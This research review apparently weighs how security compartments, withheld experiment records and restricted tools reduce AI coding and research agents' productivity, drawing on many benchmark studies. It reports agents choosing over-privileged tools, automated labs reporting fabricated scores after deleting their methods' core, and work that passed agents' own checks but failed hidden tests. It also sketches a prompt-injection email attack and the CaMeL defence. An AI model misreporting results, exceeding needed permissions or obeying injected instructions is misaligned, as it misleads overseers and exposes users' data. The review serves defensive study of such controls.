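The choice of fix seems to make little difference to the selection. For 82 tasks with two equivalent working fixes, the researchers made a separate selection for each fix, and the two overlapped by 95 per cent on average. Selections could overlap less for fixes that take different approaches.

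The researchers then ran four models on 500 of the tasks, using mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that lets a model search with ordinary shell commands.

| Model | Share of the marked lines that the agent found | Share of the agent's lines that the annotators had marked | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61% | 30% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 37% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 53% | 36% |
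| Devstral 2 | 40% | 49% | 40% |

*ContextBench* concludes that models consistently gather too much code rather than too little, but this describes only two of the four models tested, GPT-5 and Claude. Gemini and Devstral gathered less code, both relevant and irrelevant. GPT-5 and Claude also resolved more tasks, even though most of the code they gathered was irrelevant. Four models are too few to settle whether gathering more code helps, and a stronger model may be better at both finding code and writing it. Still, one would expect this pattern if missing a relevant line hurts an agent's performance more than reading an irrelevant one.

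Agents also found relevant code and then did not use it, a failure that wider access would not help with. On the benchmark's scale for this failure, GPT-5 scored 0.18 and Devstral 2 scored 0.44.

Specialised search tools made little difference. With GPT-5, mini-SWE-agent resolved 47.2 per cent of the tasks, and four more elaborate agents resolved between 45.2 and 51.2 per cent. Plain text search seems to provide most of the benefit, as long as the agent is allowed to search the relevant files.

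An agent needs to know more than where to make a change. In *Beyond Localization*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three automated repair systems the exact location of every fault in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks. All three systems improved, but none resolved half the tasks. The researchers then added material about related code or past repairs to the prompts of two systems. As controls, they added the same amount of meaningless filler, or material about a different bug in the same repository. Most of the relevant additions did better than their controls, so the benefit came from the content and not from a longer prompt, but many tasks still remained unsolved.

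### Trials of AGENTS.md files

More than 60,000 public repositories contain a file called AGENTS.md, with instructions for coding agents about the layout of the code, the tools to use and the project's conventions. If agents need more context, such a file should help them.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four combinations of model and harness on SWE-bench Lite and on 138 new tasks from 12 less well-known Python repositories whose developers had written files like AGENTS.md. On average, a task's repository held 3,337 files. The table gives the mean resolve rate across the four combinations.

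| Tasks | No context file | File written by a model | File written by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 48.8% | 48.3% | Not available |
| 138 new tasks | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither the developers' files nor the model-written ones made a statistically significant difference compared with having no file. Agents did about four points better with the developers' files than with the model-written ones, a gap that chance would produce about 4 times in 100. Model-written files raised the cost of a run by 20 to 23 per cent, mainly because agents followed the instructions in them and so ran more tests and read more files. The files did not help agents reach the code that needed changing any sooner.

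There can be a real effect even when a result is not statistically significant. An equivalence test shows how large an effect the data can rule out. Gloaguen and colleagues did not run one, but Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, did. Khatri ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, all from three Python repositories. Each agent attempted each task three times with no file, three times with the full AGENTS.md text in the prompt, and three times with a set of topic files that it could choose to open.

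Claude resolved 53.3 per cent with no file and 55.6 per cent with either the full text or the topic files. Codex resolved 58.8 per cent with no file, 56.9 per cent with the full text and 52.9 per cent with the topic files. For two of the repositories, the topic files held roughly 10 and 18 times as much text as AGENTS.md, but the extra text did not improve the results.

From these results, Khatri calculates that any effect was smaller than 10 percentage points for Claude and smaller than 15 for Codex. These limits are loose, since a fall from 55 to 45 per cent would eliminate nearly a fifth of an agent's successes. They are also uncertain, because agents either always passed or always failed most tasks, whatever the condition, so only a few tasks could show an effect. In Khatri's simulations, the Codex design would have detected a 30-point effect only 57 per cent of the time, and detecting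 a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri therefore presents the limits as descriptive.

Even a precise null result would not show that access is useless, because the agents without a context file could still read the whole repository. Most of what the file contained was already in the code or other documentation.

Two results support this explanation. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation in the 12 repositories, model-written files raised the resolve rate by 2.7 per cent on average across three of the agents. In one of the failures Khatri examined, the agent had already learned the relevant rule from the code but wrote the check incorrectly. Khatri concludes from four such near misses that agents failed for lack of skill rather than knowledge. That conclusion applies to agents that could read the code, and agents that could not might lack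 the knowledge as well.

A context file can help when it contains something that is hard to see in the code. The file for opshin, a compiler, included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt. That fell to 2.4 times with the file and 1.7 with the topic files, and Claude finished about 24 per cent sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, and Codex was no faster. But it is an example of a missing fact that slows an agent without changing the resolve rate.

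Information about the specific task had a much larger effect than general information about the repository. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the SWE-bench requests as clear, detailed specifications. In runs without a context file, this raised the resolve rate from 57.0 to 70.8 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 30.3 to 46.9 per cent for a smaller Qwen model. The model that wrote the specifications had seen the accepted fix, though it had instructions not to reveal it. Deciding what an agent needs to know is much harder in research, where nobody has seen the answer yet.

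### Tasks that span several repositories

Wang and colleagues built 120 tasks that more closely resemble the work of an agent that crosses a compartment boundary. Half are bug fixes and half are new features, and each requires changes in two or three related repositories. One task is to add the same feature to the Go, Python and Ruby versions of a monitoring library. The agent can read and edit all the repositories that need changes, and up to 20 related ones.

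The best of seven combinations of model and harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol in Codex CLI, fully resolved 42.5 per cent of the tasks and completed at least one repository in 83.3 per cent. Much of this gap would exist even if agents had no particular trouble working across repositories, because fully resolving a task requires completing every repository in it. On the two-repository tasks, the agent completed 63.1 per cent of the individual repositories. If success in one repository were independent of success in the other, it would complete both in about 40 per cent of tasks (0.631 squared). It actually completed both in 43.0 per cent.

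The run records show that in 38 per cent of its failures, this agent did not recognise all the changes that the task required. In another 59 per cent, it changed every repository that needed changing but made mistakes. Cross-boundary work is therefore hard even for an agent that can see everything. Because this agent could see everything, the figures do not measure how much an agent loses when it cannot see across the boundary.

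Wang and colleagues did restrict access in a second experiment. They took the 89 tasks whose instructions made sense for each repository separately, and gave the same agent the same instructions in two arrangements. In the joint arrangement, the agent had access to all the repositories in one run. In the separate arrangement, it did one run for each repository that needed changes, with access to only that repository, and the task counted as resolved only if every run succeeded.

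| Outcome | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| All 89 tasks resolved | 36 (40.4%) | 32 (36.0%) |
| 60 features resolved | 26 (43.3%) | 19 (31.7%) |
| 29 bug fixes resolved | 10 (34.5%) | 13 (44.8%) |
| Individual repositories completed | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Requests to the model per task | 94.7 | 296.6 |

When the other repositories were hidden, the agent succeeded on about a quarter fewer feature tasks but did better on bug fixes. The sample is small. Twelve tasks succeeded only when the other repositories were visible and eight only when they were hidden, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. For features alone the split was 11 to 4, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about one time in eight.

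Besides having different access, each separate run had a smaller job than the joint run, with the same computing budget. The smaller job explains much of the separate runs' gain. Of the repositories that the joint run failed to complete, separate runs completed 12 of the 20 it had never touched but only 5 of the 53 it had tried.

The extra budget probably hides some of the harm from the restriction. Tasks in this comparison involved 2.1 repositories on average, so each separate run made about 138 model requests to work on one repository, compared with about 95 for the joint run to work on all of them.

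Some of the losses clearly came from missing information. In a task from Ansible, a system for automating computer management, one program had to collect records from another. In the joint run, the agent read the other program's data model and used the correct table and field names. In the separate run, the agent searched for the data model, could not see it, and wrote a query with the wrong table and field. In a task from Symfony, a web framework, two repositories had to behave identically. In the joint run, the agent compared them and corrected a difference. In the separate runs, the work passed the agents' own checks, but both repositories failed the hidden tests, so a supervisor would have seen work that looked finished but was wrong.

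A laboratory might keep the benefit of a smaller job without this loss by letting each agent read every repository but change only one. Wang and colleagues did not test that arrangement. They also used well-known public projects, so the model's memory of the code may have hidden some of the loss.

### Why being able to search matters

These findings conflict less when we distinguish the context an agent is given from the code it can access. The long-prompt results show that too much irrelevant code in the prompt can hurt performance, and the trials of AGENTS.md files show that a general summary adds little for an agent that can look things up. In both cases, the agent or model could still access nearly all of the code, so neither result is evidence that a laboratory could restrict access to the rest of the code without reducing productivity.

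An agent needs to read only a small part of a repository for each task, but it is hard to tell beforehand which part. The *ContextBench* annotators could mark four files per task because they started from the finished fix. Agents that searched freely without the fix found at most about 60 per cent of the marked lines. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose ten files after reading as much of the repository as would fit in its context window. Even with eight attempts, it made 47 errors in 500 tasks.

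Based on that last figure, a fixed list of permitted files would lack a necessary file in 9 per cent of tasks. If the agent would otherwise have resolved half of those tasks, the restriction would lower the resolve rate by roughly five percentage points. A newer model would probably choose the files better. But the figure counts only files that the fix changed, and an agent also needs to read files that it does not change. Whoever draws up the list needs broad access, so a laboratory would have to trust that person or model with the code it was keeping from the agent.

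Searching can also show an agent that something is absent. Before changing a function, an agent can search for every place that uses it, and an empty result means the change is safe. Inside a compartment, an empty result may only mean that the function is used in code the agent can't see. A list of files can't fully make up for this, because the agent would need to know about code that its task does not otherwise involve.

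The average loss from these restrictions depends on how often work involves more than one repository. Wang and colleagues examined 1.73 million pull requests from 103 groups of related public repositories and found that 6.3 per cent linked to another repository in the same group. Suppose that only those changes depend on another repository, and that hiding it reduces the agent's successes on them by a quarter, as it did for features. The agent would then lose less than 2 per cent of its successes overall, nearly all of them on those changes.

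This estimate is probably too low for a laboratory. Many changes depend on another repository without linking to it. Open-source projects also tend to divide their code so that strangers can work on one part at a time, whereas a laboratory's compartments follow the sensitivity of the code. Every task in these studies also began with a written request and had a known solution. An agent investigating a failed training run may have to search the data, the model code and the cluster software to find the few lines responsible.

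## Experiment history and other agents' findings

A coding agent can usually find what it needs for a bug fix by reading the code. A research agent also needs the results of past experiments, which the code seldom contains. For example, a training program won't show whether somebody already tried a larger batch size and the run collapsed. If that experiment was run inside the company last week, the agent's underlying model can't have learned about it during its own training either. Without access to the result, the agent has to guess it or run the experiment again.

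Most of this history is attempts that did not help. In *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), four agents worked on speeding up a small program, and only 54 of their 596 attempts beat the best version so far. The other 542 were useful mainly for showing what not to try again.

It is also hard to predict who will need a result. Suppose a data team finds that a certain text filter makes training unstable. Months later, an agent on another team is investigating an unstable run. It has no reason to ask about text filters, and the data team doesn't know that anyone is investigating. In a codebase, import statements and function names give at least some clue to which files are connected, but two experiments can be relevant to each other even when neither record gives any sign of it.

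### How research agents store results

The simplest store is an archive of scored attempts. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that stores its generated programs and their scores in a database, then includes some of them in the model's prompt when generating a new one. The selection balances improving the best programs with keeping a variety of approaches. One of the system's faster methods for multiplying matrices took 15 successive changes to the starting program, so an agent without the archive would have had to find all 15 again.

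Other systems store conclusions as well as attempts. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes an agent for machine-learning competitions that runs ablations on its own code to see which parts matter. Its prompt includes summaries of earlier ablations and an instruction to focus on parts it has not yet examined. The agent in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) carries experience from one problem to another. It worked through 407 past Kaggle competitions before its makers tested it on 75 others.

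The agents in *CORAL* share one folder that holds every attempt and its score, another that holds notes, and a third that holds reusable scripts and procedures. On a puzzle about packing shapes into a small space, they made their own folder called "what NEVER worked".

In *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025), automated laboratories share their papers on a server. Each laboratory is a group of agents that reads papers, runs experiments and writes up the results. The agents can search the server with a tool that ranks all the papers by similarity to the query.

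If a security team filtered a search of past experiments by compartment, an agent that got no results couldn't tell whether the idea was untried or had failed in another compartment. Filtered code searches have the same ambiguity.

### Reusing records of earlier coding work

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE Context Bench* that more history does not always help coding agents. Their benchmark starts from 1,100 tasks in 51 public repositories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted each task, and the researchers kept full records of its attempts without filtering out poor ones. They then followed references between bug reports and pull requests to find 376 related tasks on which an agent might use those records.

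The researchers compared five arrangements on 99 of the related tasks, again with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Full records averaged about 25,600 tokens, and summaries taken from the end of those records averaged 217.

| What the agent had | Tasks resolved, out of 99 | Mean cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| No records | 26 | $0.79 |
| Access to all the full records | 26 | $0.98 |
| The full record of the related task | 27 | $0.77 |
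| Access to all the summaries | 22 | $0.91 |
| The summary of the related task | 34 | $0.85 |

This agent resolved just as many tasks without the full records as with them, for about a fifth less money. When it had to choose a record for itself, it picked the right one in only 18 per cent of tasks. With summaries, it picked the right one in 36 per cent, but it resolved four fewer tasks than with no records at all, possibly because the wrong summaries misled it.

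Losing the right summary would have done more harm, because 8 of the 34 successes disappear without it. The sample is small, and if the two sets of runs were separate samples, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. But Zhu and colleagues also gave the right summaries to five combinations of model and harness on all 376 related tasks, and all five improved. Their average resolve rate rose from 19.3 to 22.1 per cent, and they used 14 to 28 per cent fewer tokens.

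These conditions favoured reusing past work. The researchers already knew which earlier task was relevant, and in at least 113 of the 376 cases the same pull request had fixed both problems. Laboratory experiments will rarely be so closely related or explicitly linked.

Ordinary search tools mainly saved time and money. With three memory tools that retrieved past work automatically, the agent resolved 24 to 30 per cent of the 99 tasks, compared with 26 per cent without records. It finished in 4.2 to 5.0 minutes on average instead of 6.4, at a cost of $0.53 to $0.62 instead of $0.79.

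### Research agents with and without a record

The loss from removing the record is clearer on research tasks. Schmidgall and Moor used an automated laboratory to find better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini to solve MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems. The model solved 70.2 per cent without any special technique. The laboratory wrote 40 papers in sequence, each proposing and testing a technique, and read five of its own earlier papers before starting each new one. Its best technique raised the score to 78.2 per cent.

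The researchers then repeated the procedure without giving the laboratory access to its earlier papers, although it could still search the public literature. Accuracy levelled off at 73.4 to 73.8 per cent, with little progress after about ten papers. The laboratory therefore achieved less than half of the original improvement (3.6 points instead of 8.0).

The size of this loss is uncertain. Chance can easily shift a score on 500 problems by two points, and picking the best of 40 techniques favours lucky scores, although this should inflate the results of both versions. Three more runs that kept their records averaged 77.4 per cent, which suggests that the original 78.2 per cent was not a fluke. The winning technique also helped elsewhere, improving results by a relative 3.3 per cent on average across five models and four tests.

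Qu and colleagues stopped a single agent from writing notes and reusable procedures, but the agent apparently kept its log of attempts. The kernel task below is an Anthropic engineering exercise in which the agent has to reduce the number of processor cycles a small program takes, starting from 147,734.

| Task | With the record | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting techniques, accuracy on MATH-500 (Schmidgall and Moor) | 78.2% | 73.8% | 4.4 points lower |
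| Kernel, cycles; lower is better (Qu and colleagues) | 1,350 | 1,601 | 19% more cycles |
| Packing shapes, score (Qu and colleagues) | 80.2 | 77.3 | 4% lower |
| Scheduling database transactions, score (Qu and colleagues) | 4,566 | 4,444 | 3% lower |

The agent without notes still made the kernel program about 92 times faster than the starting version, compared with 109 times with notes. An agent can therefore achieve most of the speedup without notes, and mainly loses the last and hardest improvements. Frontier laboratories compete on these improvements, so a small difference in the score may matter to them.

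Notes also seem to matter more for hard problems than for easy ones. On the standard tasks, the agents wrote about one note or procedure for every 20 attempts, and attempts that used stored knowledge succeeded only two percentage points more often than the others. On the kernel and packing tasks, they wrote more than ten times as many per attempt, and the notes recorded reusable findings, such as which part of the processor was the bottleneck.

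Two other systems lost performance without stored material. *CodeEvolve* (2025) tested an archive-based system on mathematical problems that *AlphaEvolve* had also attempted. The full system beat a version in which the model received only the starting program each time, with nothing from other solutions, on every problem. The way the system used its archive also mattered. When packing 26 circles into a square, a simpler archive method needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system. In *Mem²Evolve* (2026), an agent's average score on eight general benchmarks fell from 70.2 to 67.1 when researchers removed one kind of stored experience, and to 65.5 when they removed another. These benchmarks cover tasks such as web shopping and travel planning, so the results are weaker evidence about research.

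### An agent's own record and other teams' records

An agent in a compartment would normally still see its own team's results but not anyone else's. The ablations above mostly removed the agent's own record, so they probably overstate the productivity lost to compartments.

Schmidgall and Moor tested sharing more directly by running three laboratories at the same time, each able to read the others' papers. They averaged 78.7 per cent, and the best reached 79.8. Three laboratories that worked alone, each with its own record, averaged 77.4. Sharing thus added about 1.3 points, compared with roughly 4 points from a laboratory's own record. With three laboratories in each group, the 1.3-point difference could be due to chance.

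The sharing laboratories also reached 76.2 per cent faster, after seven papers, whereas the original laboratory working alone needed 23. The seven papers are probably a count for each laboratory, which would mean the three had written about 21 between them by then. If so, sharing saved a lot of time but hardly any computing. The three laboratories spent $280 in total on 120 papers, and the single laboratory spent $92 on 40.

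In *CORAL*, agents relied heavily on each other's work. On the kernel task, 36 per cent of attempts started from another agent's code. These attempts set a new best score 17 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for all attempts, and produced two-thirds of the new records. Part of this difference may be because agents chose to copy code that was already good. On the packing task, agents copied code less often, but they referred to another agent's notes or procedures in 87 per cent of rounds.

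The researchers also compared four sharing agents with the best of four agents working alone. The sharing group did better on all three tasks tested, and the researchers conclude that extra computing does not explain the gain. That conclusion is less certain for the kernel task, where the four sharing agents made 596 evaluations and a single agent typically made 56, or about 224 for four. Each run continued until progress stopped, so the sharing group may have won partly by working longer. But it may have had more to try because its agents kept getting ideas from each other.

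### Repeating failed experiments

When agents in two compartments cannot see each other's failed experiments, both groups may spend compute on the same failures. The following numbers are illustrative and are given in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour.

Agents in the SUMMIT compartment plan 50 small training runs, each testing one change to a model. Each run uses 64 GPUs for 12 hours, or 768 GPU-hours, so the programme uses 38,400 GPU-hours. Five of the changes work. Of the 45 that fail, 20 had already failed in the ALPINE compartment. Repeating those 20 uses 20 × 768 = 15,360 GPU-hours, 40 per cent of SUMMIT's total.

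Opening ALPINE's log to SUMMIT would save only part of that, because agents have to find the relevant entries. In SWE-ContextBench, search methods found the right past task 18 to 73 per cent of the time. If SUMMIT's agents find half of the 20 entries and skip those runs, they save 7,680 GPU-hours, or 20 per cent of the budget.

A change that failed in ALPINE might work in SUMMIT, where the model or the data is different. SUMMIT uses 38,400 GPU-hours to get five useful changes, or 7,680 for each. If even one of the ten changes its agents skipped would have worked, losing it cancels the whole saving from skipping them. A log of failures therefore helps only if failure in one setting is a good predictor of failure in another. Agents can judge this much better if the log records each experiment's conditions as well as its outcome.

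Sharing doesn't prevent all duplication. Schmidgall and Moor found that their laboratories sometimes tested similar ideas despite having access to each other's papers, because they had started before the others published. Since parallel work already causes some duplication, a laboratory should attribute to the restriction only the extra duplication that compartments cause. None of these experiments measured this extra duplication.

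### Facts that only make sense together

Repeated experiments waste computing, but the team still gets its answer. The loss is more serious when each compartment holds part of an answer and nobody can combine the parts. Psychologists study this problem in human groups with "hidden profile" tasks. Every member knows some of the same facts, which point to the wrong choice, and each also knows something the others don't. The group can find the right choice only by combining what each member knows privately.

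*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents 65 tasks in which the facts needed for a good decision are split among several language model agents. In one, four agents decide where to send people in an emergency. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these two facts show that the bridge is dangerous. The remaining two agents hold facts that rule out the tunnel to East Town, which leaves the road to North Hill.

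Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 30.1 per cent for groups whose members each had some of the facts, even after discussion. Before the discussion, when each agent had only its own facts, accuracy was between 8 and 22 per cent depending on the model. Agents in strict compartments cannot talk to each other, so each would still have only its own facts.

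The groups failed mainly because agents did not mention what only they knew. Li and colleagues showed this by changing how agents communicated on 18 of the tasks.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 4% | 17% |
| Free discussion, with one agent summarising each round | 24% | 71% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts per round and an objection to the leading option, then all decide | 80% | 73% |
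| Each agent reveals all its facts at the start | 93% | 98% |

Once all the facts had been shared, the models combined them almost perfectly. Telling agents to share all their information was much less effective. In a separate test on three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 23 per cent by default and 47 per cent with this instruction. Accuracy also fell from 51 per cent for groups of three agents to 2 per cent for groups of seven, although the larger groups worked on different tasks and most group sizes were tested on only a handful.

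These tasks are close to a worst case. The researchers designed the common facts to be misleading, and kept a generated task only if agents with partial information nearly always got it wrong. Results also varied a lot between models, and the best of the 15, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67 per cent with divided facts. In most research, a team's own results will point at least roughly in the right direction. The tasks are more like a case where a published method looks promising, but teams in three compartments have each found a different reason why it fails at large scale. Each reason might look minor on its own, so all three teams carry on with the method.

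The failures resemble those of human groups and of the subagents that Mohammadi and colleagues gave parts of a connected coding task. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review of hidden-profile experiments in which groups of people spent much more time on facts that everyone knew than on facts that only one member knew. Letting agents communicate therefore recovers only part of what is lost by dividing information, unless something makes them exchange the facts that matter.

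### Whether isolation keeps research diverse

Keeping agents' notes separate could also help research. Agents that read the same notes may all pursue the same idea, and one false result in a shared record can mislead every agent that reads it.

Schmidgall and Moor found that some of their agents' papers reported numbers that did not match the experiments. In some cases an automatic repair step had deleted the core of a method to remove an error, and the program then printed realistic but randomly generated scores. The researchers caught these cases by checking the code and output by hand before accepting a score. Without such checks, a made-up score could easily look like the best result in the archive. A compartment boundary would limit how far the error spreads, but it would also keep out people and agents who might notice it.

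Shared memory can also do worse than no memory. In *CoMem* (2026), a group of agents scored 67.8 on formal planning problems without memory, but 59.5 and 52.8 with two existing systems for sharing memory. *CoMem* attributes this to agents filling the store with unverified attempts and to agents with different roles becoming too alike, though the scores do not show how much each cause contributed. The paper's own design, which keeps individual memories alongside a shared one, did better than no memory. With a stronger group of agents, the gain on the planning problems was 2.7 points. The damage therefore seems to come from sharing memory carelessly.

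There is less evidence that sharing makes agents think alike. Qu and colleagues compared the keywords in the titles of different agents' attempts. On average, two agents had in common 43 per cent of all the keywords that either used on the kernel task, and 31 per cent on the packing task. The researchers conclude that more than half of each agent's vocabulary was unique. But if two agents use equally many keywords, a 43 per cent overlap means that each shares about 60 per cent of its keywords with the other. The agents' attempts still varied a fair amount, but without the same measurement for isolated agents, nobody can tell whether sharing reduced that variety.

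*Prism* (2026) reports that groups whose members explored more varied solutions improved more often, with a correlation of 0.91. The benefit shrank when the members differed too much. All the agents shared a memory, so the result shows that variety is useful but not that agents should be isolated to achieve it. Removing collaboration from the same system made its results worse on a route-planning problem.

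Designers of archive-based systems already use partial isolation deliberately. *AlphaEvolve* borrows from "island" methods, in which several populations of solutions develop separately and good solutions are occasionally copied between them. *CodeEvolve* found that the pattern of these transfers partly determined whether it could beat *AlphaEvolve*'s results. A laboratory could do the same with research agents by having some of them work without the shared record for a week and then comparing what they found.

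Security compartments are a poor substitute for this, because they block sharing even when one team finds something another could use. The two direct comparisons between sharing and isolated research agents also favour sharing, but too weakly to show that separate teams would lose much.

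## Experiments that restrict agents' tools and permissions

A laboratory can limit what an agent can do as well as what it can read. It can remove a tool that duplicates another, such as a file editor when the agent also has a shell. It can remove a capability entirely, such as web search. It can also leave the tools in place and block particular actions, such as sending protected text to another team. Security writers often discuss all three restrictions under "least privilege", the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires, but these restrictions affect an agent's work very differently.

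### Fewer tools with the same powers

Removing duplicate tools seems to have almost no effect on how many tasks an agent completes. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) gave the same agents three sets of tools. The full set had a shell and the usual tools for reading, searching and editing files. The shell set left out only the file editor. The code set had a single tool that ran Python and shell code.

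The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 on 93 computing tasks, such as data processing and machine-learning engineering, and 100 bug fixes from SWE-bench. Each agent attempted every task three times with each set of tools. The table compares the code set with the cheaper of the other two sets, which was the shell set for the computing tasks and the full set for the bug fixes.

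| Tasks and agent | Pass rate with the code set | Cost with the code set |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, Claude Code | No change | 24.6% lower |
| Computing, Codex | 2.5 points higher | 6.7% lower |
| Bug fixes, Claude Code | 1.7 points lower | 14.4% higher |
| Bug fixes, Codex | 0.3 points higher | 19.9% lower |

None of the differences in pass rate was statistically significant. The only significant differences in cost were the reductions of 24.6 and 19.9 per cent. Between 74 and 95 per cent of tasks had the same outcome in all nine runs, depending on the agent and the type of task.

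The effect on cost depended on how each agent worked. With the code set, Claude had to write a short script for every edit, and it produced about 40 per cent more output tokens on the bug fixes. Much of its extra cost came from bugs it could not reliably fix. On the bugs it usually fixed with every set of tools, the code set cost only 4.1 per cent more. Codex combined several operations in one script, so it made 17.1 tool calls per bug instead of 22.9, and its scripts printed less unneeded text. But Codex's bug fixes cost 4.8 per cent more with the shell set than with the full set, so a shorter list of tools did not always save money.

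Older models seem to have depended more on their tools. Yang, Yu and Desell cite a 2024 experiment in which purpose-built file tools raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench by 10.7 percentage points over a plain shell. A more recent agent with only a shell resolves over 74 per cent of SWE-bench Verified.

These results are reassuring about productivity but show little about secrecy, because all three sets of tools let the agent run any program and so none limited which files it could open. A laboratory might find a single tool easier to monitor, but it would still need the operating system to control which files and network addresses the agent can reach.

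### Taking away web search

A shell without a network connection cannot replace web search. A laboratory might want to remove search because a query can reveal what the agent is working on. In *BeyondSWE*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured how search affects performance on 500 programming tasks that often require information from outside the repository. They ran eight models in the same harness with and without tools for searching the web and reading pages. They blocked pages from the repository that the agent was working on so that it could not look up the solution.

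The scores below are averages over the eight models. The score is the resolve rate for the first three types of task and the share of tests passed for the last.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Without search | With search | Models that did better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs that involve other repositories | 200 | 41.8 | 43.1 | 4 / 3 |
| Bugs in specialist scientific software | 72 | 31.9 | 35.3 | 6 / 1 |
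| Adapting code to a new version of a library | 178 | 39.7 | 40.9 | 5 / 3 |
| Building a repository from a description | 50 | 53.5 | 54.1 | 5 / 3 |

Across the four task types, search raised the average score from 41.7 to 43.4, so removing it would lower the average by about 4 per cent. Of the 32 combinations of model and task type, 20 improved with search, 10 got worse and 2 stayed the same. If the combinations were independent and search had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten. The largest gain was on scientific software, where each model fixed two or three more bugs with search.

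Search sometimes misled the agents. One agent looked up a newer version of the web framework Django than its project supported and wrote code that did not work with the project's older tests. Another searched for an ambiguous term and got pages about unrelated subjects. A third needed details from source code but found only general documentation.

The average probably understates the loss for an agent that searches well. Chen, Meng and colleagues also tested Codex with GPT-5.4, which could already search the web under its default prompt and scored 48.5. When they changed the prompt to make search part of its coding work, it searched about 2.8 times as often and scored 56.7. Its score on scientific software rose by 19.4 points. The new prompt changed the agent's instructions, not its access, so it may have helped in other ways. But if most of the 8.2-point gain came from searching, removing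 search would lower this agent's score by several times the average loss.

A laboratory could avoid some of this loss by keeping its own copy of public documentation and papers, so that agents could search them without sending queries outside. This would not replace the laboratory's internal record, since the automated laboratory in Schmidgall and Moor's experiment did worse without its own papers even though it could still search public ones.

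Neither of these experiments took away the ability to run code. A model can sometimes fix a bug without running code, as Jiang and colleagues found with their long prompts. But if a research agent could not run code, someone would have to run each experiment for it and return the results, so a total ban would remove most of the reason for using the agent. A laboratory is more likely to confine the agent to certain machines, with a fixed computing budget and no outside connection. The productivity loss would then depend on whether those machines had the data and software that the experiments required.

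### How often agents need the stronger tool

Removing a powerful tool does little to reduce an agent's productivity if the agent can do the same job with a weaker one. For example, an agent can answer a question about someone's calendar with a tool that reads only the calendar, or with one that can also open their email and files. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested which tools agents choose in such cases. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios, each with three tools with narrow permissions and three with broader ones.

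Agents often chose the broader tools. Within five turns, models used one in anywhere from under 10 per cent of scenarios (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5) to 64.9 per cent (the small model Qwen3-8B). In the coding scenarios, the range was 6.0 to 65.7 per cent.

GPT-5.2 usually chose a broader tool only after a narrower one had returned an error. The researchers made the narrow tools return temporary errors, such as a failed connection, that were unrelated to permissions. In 5 scenarios GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately, in 13 it tried one narrow tool first, and in 35 it tried two first. A laboratory that based permissions on the tools its agents had used would therefore permit some broader tools that the agents had tried only because narrower ones were temporarily failing.

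ToolPrivBench cannot show how often agents need a broad tool, because its designers made every narrow tool sufficient and reviewers discarded any scenario where one was not. The researchers also measured which tools the agents chose, not whether they finished the task, so the results do not show how well agents would have done without the broad tools.

There is some evidence from real products that companies grant permissions their agents do not need. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, examined nine connectors that link ChatGPT or Claude to services such as Gmail and Notion. Six requested more permissions than their listed functions required. ChatGPT's connector for Google Calendar requested permissions covering 12 operations when permissions covering 5 would have been enough. Removing the surplus would not disable any listed function. *SkillScope* (2026) reports that 6,590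 of 68,312 published agent skills, or about one in ten, could take actions beyond what the user's task required. (A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load.)

Training can also make agents less likely to choose tools with unnecessary permissions. Yang, Bu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer narrow tools and to keep trying them after temporary errors. Its use of the broader tools fell from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent, and its scores on three general tests changed by less than one point. Ordinary safety training made another model refuse far more harmful requests, but that model's use of unnecessarily broad tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent.

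### Rules about where information can go

Some systems let an agent keep a tool but restrict which information the agent can use with that tool. Suppose an office worker tells an agent, "Find the invoice in the supplier's latest email and send the amount to accounts." The email contains a hidden instruction to send the company's bank details to an outside address, a kind of attack called prompt injection. An ordinary agent has the whole email in its context and might follow the instruction.

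CaMeL, one of several defences that Zhu, Tseng and colleagues describe, divides the job between two models. A planning model is given only the worker's request and writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the amount and send it to accounts. A reading model reads the email but has no tools, and can only return the amount in a fixed format. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Its rules allow text from the email to supply the amount but not to change the recipient. The hidden sentence has no effect because the model that reads it cannot send anything.

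This works well when the planning model can write the whole plan in advance. But if the worker says, "Do whatever the supplier asks in the email," the right actions depend on text the planning model is not allowed to see. An agent investigating a failed training run has the same problem at almost every step.

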